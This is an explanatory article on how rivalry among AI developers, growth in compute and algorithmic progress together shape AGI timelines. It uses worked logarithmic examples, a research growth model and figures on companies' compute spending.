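# How competition among AI developers, compute growth and algorithmic progress together affect AGI timelines

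## What sets the date of AGI and where competition enters

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. How soon it arrives depends on how fast computing power grows and how fast the methods for using it improve. Both depend in part on the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, and on how hard they compete. This competition probably brings AGI nearer in some ways, but it can also waste effort, and nobody has measured the net effect directly.

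### Which milestone

There is no generally agreed threshold for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a somewhat lower bar, a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a much higher one. It counts a system as AGI only if it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and calls such a system top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The group also forecasts a narrower milestone that it expects sooner, the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In an illustrative scenario, *Prizes, Shared Hazard,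 and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), puts the Automated Coder and TED-AI 18 months apart if development runs at full speed.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades, even when the milestones sound nearly alike. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so neither date deserves much weight, but the 69-year gap between them is still informative.

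Some of the confusion comes from mixing up what a system can do with how people use it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when products and workplaces use it widely; and when productivity or employment visibly changes. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the whole sector became more productive, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did. Most arguments about competition concern the first of these dates.

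Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had already reached AGI, and that he left users to decide whether its new model met the definition. Australian specialists disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). No test will settle such a dispute while the parties define AGI differently. OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same problem when they signed an agreement whose terms depended on AGI's arrival. As the software developer Simon Willison observes, such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter.

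### Compute and algorithms

Compute usually means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to build and run AI. It can be measured in arithmetic operations, which suit a single training run, or in chips and chip-hours, which suit a company's whole fleet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

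A developer uses these chips to train new models on very large amounts of data and to run experiments that test research ideas before anyone commits to a full training run. It also uses them for safety research, which looks for ways to make models less likely to cause harm, and to run the models that answer customers. As Gan stresses, all of these uses draw on the same stock, so a chip-hour used for one is unavailable for the others.

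Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and other research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that most research compute goes into finding out what works.

Much of what researchers discover raises algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Better methods and better data both raise it. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The compute needed to match its performance has since fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements.

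Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer trains its next model with four times as many operations, using algorithms that need only a third of the compute to reach the same capability, effective compute rises twelvefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) expresses this as Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute, A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, and F is some function that converts their product into capability, Y. In that paper, Y is the length of software task that an AI can complete.

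The formula treats better methods and more chips as interchangeable, which is convenient but not quite right. The AI Futures Project points out that comparing the efficiency of two methods requires choosing a measure of capability on which to call them equal. Its forecasters also increasingly doubt that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Gan assumes that the pace of capability progress has an elasticity of one half with respect to research compute, so the pace rises with the square root of research compute. A developer that quadruples its research compute only doubles its pace, and one that adds 10 percent gains about 5 percent. With an elasticity of one, quadrupling the compute would quadruple the pace. Any argument about competition depends heavily on the elasticity,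 because it determines how much faster a company progresses when rivalry leads it to spend more.

### A worked example

Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as the best models have today. Suppose also that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, rates not far from recent measurements. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year, and AGI arrives after *t* years, where 12 to the power *t* equals 1,000. Taking logarithms gives

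*t* = log 1,000 / log 12 ≈ 2.8 years.

If compute growth slows to twofold a year, perhaps because investors lose patience, while efficiency still improves threefold, combined yearly growth falls from twelvefold to sixfold. The wait is then log 1,000 / log 6, or about 3.9 years, which is about 13 months longer than before.

The threshold of 1,000 is invented. With a threshold of 10,000, the same two growth paths take 3.7 and 5.1 years. The slower path also assumes that compute growth and algorithmic progress are independent. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a slowdown in compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too, and reaching 1,000 would then take more than 3.9 years.

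A claim that competition "speeds things up" can mean that it causes a single jump or a faster rate of growth, and the two affect the date quite differently. In the example, if developers doubled their training compute overnight and then returned to the same growth rate, they would reach the threshold log 2 / log 12 of a year sooner, a little over three months, however far away it was. A lasting change in the growth rate has a larger effect the further away the threshold is. The slowdown in compute growth delays the nearer threshold by 13 months and the more distant one by 17.

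### Four channels

A company is racing when it develops AI faster than it would if it and its rivals all had to follow the same speed limit. Racing can change the date of AGI by affecting four things: how much companies spend in total, what share goes to research, how much they duplicate or share discoveries, and how willing they are to wait for safety.

The most visible effect of competition is to raise total spending. A company that fears falling behind raises more money and orders more chips, and investors who hope to back the winner supply the funds. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This spending brings AGI nearer unless it mostly bids up the price of a fixed supply of chips. Even with a fixed supply, the leading developers could still have taken compute from other users at the end of 2025, when Epoch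 AI estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute. Competition also delays AGI through fragmentation, the division of an industry's people and compute among more developers. Five companies with a fifth of the chips each cannot train as large a model as one company with all of them could.

The research share is the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to making models more capable. A developer that wants to reach AGI first can speed up its research without buying more chips by taking them from customers or safety research. But developers also compete for customers, and serving customers takes chips. A developer competing hard for users might therefore put a smaller share into research than a monopolist would, although the revenue may pay for more chips later. A developer that raises its research share from 25 to 50 percent doubles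 its research compute, but it can do so only once more before the share reaches 100 percent.

Discoveries are harder to observe. Rivals who keep secrets repeat one another's experiments, and if most research compute goes to exploration, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the waste could be large. But several teams that attack a problem in different ways may solve it sooner than one team would. Discoveries also spread between developers through publication, staff moves, copying or theft, a process called diffusion. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. This clearly helps the companies that are behind, but it is less clear whether it hastens AGI, because a leader that expects others to copy its discoveries has less reason to pay for them.

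People worry most that competition will make developers less willing to wait for safety. A developer can hold back a system, or put off training a stronger one, until it understands the risks, but it loses ground to its rivals while it waits. If it rushes instead, it endangers everyone and, in Gan's analysis, bears only part of that danger itself. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared a competitive race in the late stages of AGI development without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI said in its 2026 principles that it expects to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further, according to Euronews (2026).

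Developers do sometimes wait. Fried reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing. That delayed customers' access to the model, but not necessarily the capability itself. If haste led to a serious accident, governments might halt development, and AGI would then arrive later than if developers had been more careful.

### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

Measuring how competition affects the date of AGI would require comparing the AI industry with an otherwise identical one that had a single developer, or several developers under a common speed limit, and no such industry exists. Spending, chip supply and the quality of algorithms have all grown while developers were competing, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth competition caused. A company that triples its spending on compute may be afraid of its rivals, or it may have more customers than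 it can serve. Epoch AI attributes Anthropic's recent moves to secure compute to rapidly growing demand for its models, and a monopolist with the same customers might have bought chips too. Comparing countries does not help much, because their developers learn from one another and respond to one another's releases. A lab could test how compute affects progress by rationing its researchers' chips, but it could not run a similar test of competition because it cannot remove its rivals.

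Forecasts are limited evidence about when AGI will arrive. AGI has no precedent, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to check forecasters' calibration. Forecasts also include assumptions about competition. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which deliberately excludes any decision to slow down.

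Researchers have to combine several kinds of evidence to estimate how competition affects AGI timelines. Measured trends show how fast the industry is moving, including whatever speed competition adds. Researchers can use a growth model to estimate how much later AGI would come if compute grew more slowly, but they need another source for the size of the slowdown. Game theorists can estimate it by working out how fast rivals would choose to go with and without a common rule, but they have to assume what the prizes and risks are. Checking those assumptions against the real companies requires data on what the companies spend, how they divide their chips, how quickly their ideas reach competitors, and how much of their research AI already does.

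## Measurements of compute growth and algorithmic progress

Compute is much easier to measure than algorithmic efficiency, the other input that sets the date of AGI. Manufacturers report chip sales, analysts can estimate data centres' power use, and some developers disclose their spending. There are no comparable records for algorithmic efficiency, and estimates of its growth range from about 3× to 60× per year.

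### Chips and training runs

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after faster growth in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show compute capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold. Counting raw operations therefore understates the growth in how much work the chips can do.

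The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the market as a whole. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power use roughly tripled each year, and newer chips also do more operations per watt. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

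A group of developers can increase its compute faster than the world's total grows only by taking a larger share of that total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, up from a year earlier. If the five best-resourced developers together held half of the world's AI compute at that point, and their compute grew 3.5 times a year while the world's grew 2.6 times, they would hold all of it after log 2 / log (3.5/2.6), or about 2.3 years. After that, competition could speed up the growth of their compute only if it led manufacturers to make more chips.

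Figures for single training runs are older and less reliable. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* cited an Epoch AI trend in which the compute used for the largest runs grew 4.5 times a year, but predicted slower growth, perhaps 3.5 times a year or much less. Developers now usually keep the size of their runs secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders' guesses can be well off. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's models.

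### Crediting the remainder to algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They estimate how much better a new model should be given its extra compute, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, by subtracting the growth of labour and machinery from the growth of output.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's skill at predicting text to its size and the amount of training data. They then let each unit of size and data count for more in later years, and estimated the rate of improvement that best fitted the models' measured performance. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which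 is a 2.8-fold improvement per year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with two similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, and an estimate based on the falling price of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, is 3 times a year. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since one of the three figures is a guess and another is based on prices instead of training compute.

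The remainder attributed to algorithmic progress also includes whatever the analyst failed to count. Better training data is one example, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Errors in the compute figures also affect the remainder. If outsiders overstate every model's compute by the same factor, their estimate of the growth rate doesn't change, but if they overstate it more for recent models, they overestimate compute growth and so underestimate algorithmic progress.

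### Why the estimates differ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 6 times a year, twice the earlier figure. It uses a broader measure of capability, combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which puts all the models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on that scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

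Both estimates may be right for the period and measure they use. The data for the 2024 estimate end in 2023 and mostly concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They appeared at about the same time as the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

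Pretraining measures miss much of this. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost identical losses but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Three versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025 also had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the ECI of open-weight reasoning models still rises at a constant loss, about half as fast as it does among the best such models.

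Loss can also improve faster than capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these losses and found that they had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Growth in the ECI did not speed up nearly as much. Measuring algorithmic progress by loss would therefore give a very different answer for 2026 than measuring it by benchmarks.

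*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the field, although the companies could measure their own progress far better than outsiders can. The highest figure in circulation is about 10 times a year. Davidson (2026) mentions it as a rumour in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and guesses how a company would calculate it.

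His example uses invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It works out that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, and divides that by 3 × 10^25 to get a gain of about 3.3. But some methods work better in larger runs, so part of that gain came from the extra compute. To exclude that part, the company could train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5. A rumoured tenfold gain may also be partly due to growth in compute.

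### Reaching a level first and matching it later

The largest estimates of algorithmic progress measure the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate comes from a line drawn through the models from 2023 to 2025 that were the most efficient of their time.

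Such a line is steep if the early models on it were inefficient. The first developer to reach a level of capability wants the best model it can get and has little reason to save compute. A later developer can aim a small model at exactly that level, and can also train it on the stronger model's output (distillation). Part of the fall in compute then reflects a wasteful starting point or borrowed results, and is little evidence of how fast methods improve. Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter argued that training compute is a poorer guide to a model's cost now that developers can also increase capability by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

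Even if the catch-up rate is right, AGI forecasts shouldn't use it. Nobody has built an AGI that others could reproduce with less compute, so the leader has to find methods that work beyond the existing frontier. In the earlier worked example, the wait for AGI was 2.8 years with algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year. With sixfold growth, it is 2.2 years. Using the catch-up rate of 16 would shorten it to 1.7 years, but only by assuming that developers can discover new methods as fast as they can copy existing ones.

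The catch-up rate is the one that matters for followers. Suppose a developer can afford a tenth of the compute the leader used to first reach some level. If the compute needed for that level falls threefold a year, the developer waits log 10 / log 3, or 2.1 years. If it falls 16-fold a year, the wait is ten months, and if it falls 60-fold, less than seven. Faster catch-up brings more rivals close to the frontier without making the frontier move faster, though a shorter lead may put more pressure on the leader to hurry. The leading developers are already close together. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is four or five months of progress at the frontier's pace.

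### Which innovations produced the gains

A remainder does not show which inventions produced it, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. After each change, they measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same skill at predicting text.

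They tested activation functions (the formula each artificial neuron applies), positional encodings (which mark where a word stands in the text), normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), and learning-rate schedules and optimisers (which govern how training adjusts the network). Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs (an older type of network) to Transformers, gives 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

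Some innovations were too hard to test this way, so the researchers used estimates from other studies: about 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each word, about 3 times for better data, and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by the gains from the innovations they did test gives about 76 times. The 22,000 is roughly 290 times larger than this total, which covers what they could find at small scale.

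Comparing networks of different sizes revealed most of the missing gain, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend holds at larger scales, the same invention gave an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels.

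A change in how developers divided compute between model size and data also produced larger gains at larger scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and less on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. By 2023 that correction had raised efficiency by another factor of 3.7. Improvements that work equally well at any scale added a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale, used here because the factors multiply. A factor of 6.5 still separates the total from 22,000.

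### Compute or time

Researchers usually state algorithmic progress as a rate per year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute, rather than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most of that progress. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 per year over the same period, and each increase enlarged the Transformer's advantage.

The paper illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but using no new ideas. The efficiency of the series grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. An analyst who used LSTMs as the baseline would therefore report steady algorithmic progress even though only the training compute had increased.

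If this is how most progress happens, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Developers would gain less from their existing methods. They would also find it harder to discover new ones, because a method that works well at large scale can look mediocre in a small experiment. The largest developers would benefit most from each discovery.

The argument depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. A small error in the measured slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023.

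Other evidence suggests that methods have improved at modest scale too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a gain of about 2.5 times a year on a small, fixed target, all of it after the Transformer's invention. GPT-2 may have been an inefficient starting point, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 700. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares families of openly documented models, the oldest from 2021, and reports a more than tenfold gain on a test of common sense without distillation or synthetic data. Together, these results make it hard to believe that almost all progress since the Transformer has come from scale.

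### Small training runs at a company with many chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers base shared limits on pretraining loss, and his main argument is that loss alone is not a good enough measure for setting those limits.

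Kaplan's statement seems to contradict the conclusion that Gundlach and colleagues reached. Whether algorithms have dominated depends partly on which estimate is used. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, algorithms supply 42 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold instead, they supply 54 percent, or 72 percent if training compute only doubles each year. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, which is consistent with Kaplan's statement.

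The two accounts conflict over the mechanism if Anthropic's training runs have barely grown. The advantage of transformers over older networks increases only as runs get larger, so that effect could not have produced much of Claude's recent improvement. But Anthropic disclosed only an upper limit on training compute, not a growth rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26 operations in early 2025, according to a note that Willison (2025) posted, which added that future models would be much bigger. Training compute could grow ninefold across a series of models, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 operations, and still stay below 10^26.

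*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, notes that the total includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large second stage of training. But the word "most" allows for exceptions, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. If the largest runs have kept growing, scale may still have contributed to progress in the strongest models.

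Total compute has clearly grown, even if final training runs have not. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in training. At that rate, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete 10^26 operations in under two days. A company with a fleet close to that size can keep its final training runs small and still do a great deal of research. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it.

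*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations in the pretraining of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than that, so they could have run more such projects each year, or larger ones. Barnett nevertheless doubts that caps on compute alone would slow innovation dramatically, a more optimistic view than that of Gundlach and colleagues.

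Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from how researchers attribute progress. When a company spends a billion dollars' worth of chip time to find a method that halves the cost of training, the standard calculation counts the whole gain as algorithmic. Kaplan can be right that better methods drove recent progress even if compute made those methods possible. It is still unclear how much the methods would have improved with fewer chips. Answering that from the record would require knowing how much compute went into training each model and how much went into the experiments behind its methods, and no developer has published both.

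## Growth models: how a slowdown in compute delays AI progress

A growth model can estimate how much algorithms would have improved with fewer chips, but only by assuming how research uses chips to produce better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of this kind in November 2025, in which halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of AI capability because algorithmic progress slows too.

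### The model step by step

The equation for capability is the one for effective compute, Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. A further equation describes how the algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that a developer spends on trying out research ideas (experiment compute), and k is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much faster discoveries come when researchers run more experiments. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the pace, while a lower value means some of the extra experiments are redundant. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Economists have used equations of this form since the 1990s to explain how research drives economic growth.

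Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Extra experiments raise the top of this fraction and past discoveries raise the bottom. If algorithms improve too fast for the supply of experiments, the bottom outgrows the top and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the top outgrows the bottom and progress speeds up. Growth is steady only when the two rise at the same rate, which means that β × (growth of A) equals λ × (growth of E), or

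growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Steady algorithmic progress therefore requires a steadily growing supply of chips, and algorithms improve half as fast if that supply grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, a developer that adds 1 percent to all its research compute eventually gains almost 2 percent in effective compute, about half from larger training runs and half from better algorithms.

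These growth rates are logarithmic. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, so half of it is one doubling a year.

### The worked example with slower algorithms

In the earlier worked example, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year lengthened the wait for a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute from 2.8 to 3.9 years. In the model, algorithmic growth halves too, from threefold to the square root of three, or about 1.73-fold. Effective compute then grows 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 times a year, and

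*t* = log 1,000 / log 3.46 ≈ 5.6 years.

The total delay is 33 months, of which slower training compute alone accounts for 13.

This calculation overstates the delay because it applies the long-run result from the first day of the slowdown. When chip purchases slow down, algorithms keep improving at close to the old rate for a while before slowing too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment takes some months while compute grows as fast as it has recently, and slightly longer in a slowdown. If λ is 1, half of the fall in algorithmic growth in the example takes about seven months, and the wait is 5.1 years. If λ is 0.5, the adjustment takes twice as long and the wait is 4.8 years.

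| Yearly growth | Wait for a 1,000-fold gain | Wait for a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Compute 2×, algorithms still 3× | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| Compute 2×, algorithms slow gradually (λ = 1) | 5.1 years | 7.0 years |
| Compute 2×, algorithms 1.73× at once | 5.6 years | 7.4 years |

### OpenAI's spending plans and the delays they imply

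To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues measured capability by time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task an AI agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. The horizon at a 50 percent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

They projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as in the past until around 2028, and more slowly afterwards.

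The slowdown delays AI's ability to complete one-week tasks with 50 percent success by about two years. For one-month tasks, it delays 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033, and 80 percent success by seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because developers reach the easier ones mostly while compute is still growing fast.

OpenAI has since raised its planned spending on compute. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that in February 2026 the company gave investors a compute spending target of about $600 billion by 2030, and that a private presentation in July put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The two figures may not cover the same spending.

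Even the larger figure implies a slowdown. Starting from the roughly $50 billion planned for 2026, spending would have to grow at a constant rate of about 65 percent a year to total $856 billion over five years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that compute would grow a little over twofold a year, roughly half the recent fourfold rate on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's plans therefore imply a slowdown close to the halving in the worked example.

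### What the end of rivalry would cost

OpenAI is spending more at least partly in response to rivals. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes an earlier increase in the company's planned spending as an attempt to give its models an edge while companies compete intensely for compute. In the example, if rivalry ended and compute growth halved as a result, AGI would arrive 13 months later when counting only the effect of smaller training runs. With λ at 1, and after allowing for the lag, the model gives a delay of about 28 months.

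A one-off loss of chips also delays AGI by longer than it might seem. Suppose developers lost half their compute overnight and then returned to fourfold annual growth. The smaller training runs alone would delay AGI by a little over three months, but in the model the delay eventually reaches six months, the time compute takes to double.

Ending rivalry could also let developers stop repeating one another's secret experiments, which might double the number of useful experiments they get from the same chips. In the example, this would eventually produce a one-time 1.73-fold improvement in algorithms, worth about five months at the slower growth rate. To make up for a lasting halving of compute growth before the 1,000-fold threshold, pooling would have to multiply useful experiments nearly eightyfold, which is hard to believe.

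But rivalry may add much less to growth than that. If ending it lowered compute growth only from 4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, the long-run delay would be under four months, and pooling would cancel the delay if it multiplied the number of useful experiments by about 2.3. Ending duplication could plausibly achieve that. So the model can support either conclusion about competition, depending on how much of the growth in compute comes from rivalry, which the model does not estimate.

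### How long compute can keep growing

Epoch AI has examined several times whether suppliers can keep compute growing at its recent pace. Its 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 2,000 times the 10^26 operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The report projected that electric power would be the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also found that growth could continue to the end of the decade, but listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons it might slow.

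Large projects also take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and compute worth $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five. Investors are unlikely to commit such sums before seeing returns on the previous project, so longer projects also delay the next investment. On that reasoning, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

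That slowdown has not started. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, and the company's budget has since tripled in a year. Companies can also build data centres quickly. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply could meet only about 70 percent of demand. Broadcom, which designs chips for OpenAI, said that land, power and data centre buildings would determine when new capacity comes into use.

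Money may become scarce at about the same time. The rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave to invest $800 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). Their cash flow after dividends was $644 billion in the year to June, so they are relying more on debt. Moody's expects their investment to pass $1 trillion in 2027, while chip shortages and limited power make construction slower and more expensive.

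Forecasts for later years imply much slower growth. S&P Global Market Intelligence expects the five largest of these companies to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, as reported in 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). With spending starting at roughly $800 billion, that total implies growth of about 20 percent a year. But analysts have tended to guess too low. S&P's forecast was $5.3 trillion in August. TrendForce also raised its forecast for nine American and Chinese cloud companies, and now expects their investment to grow 60 percent in 2027 after 106 percent in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

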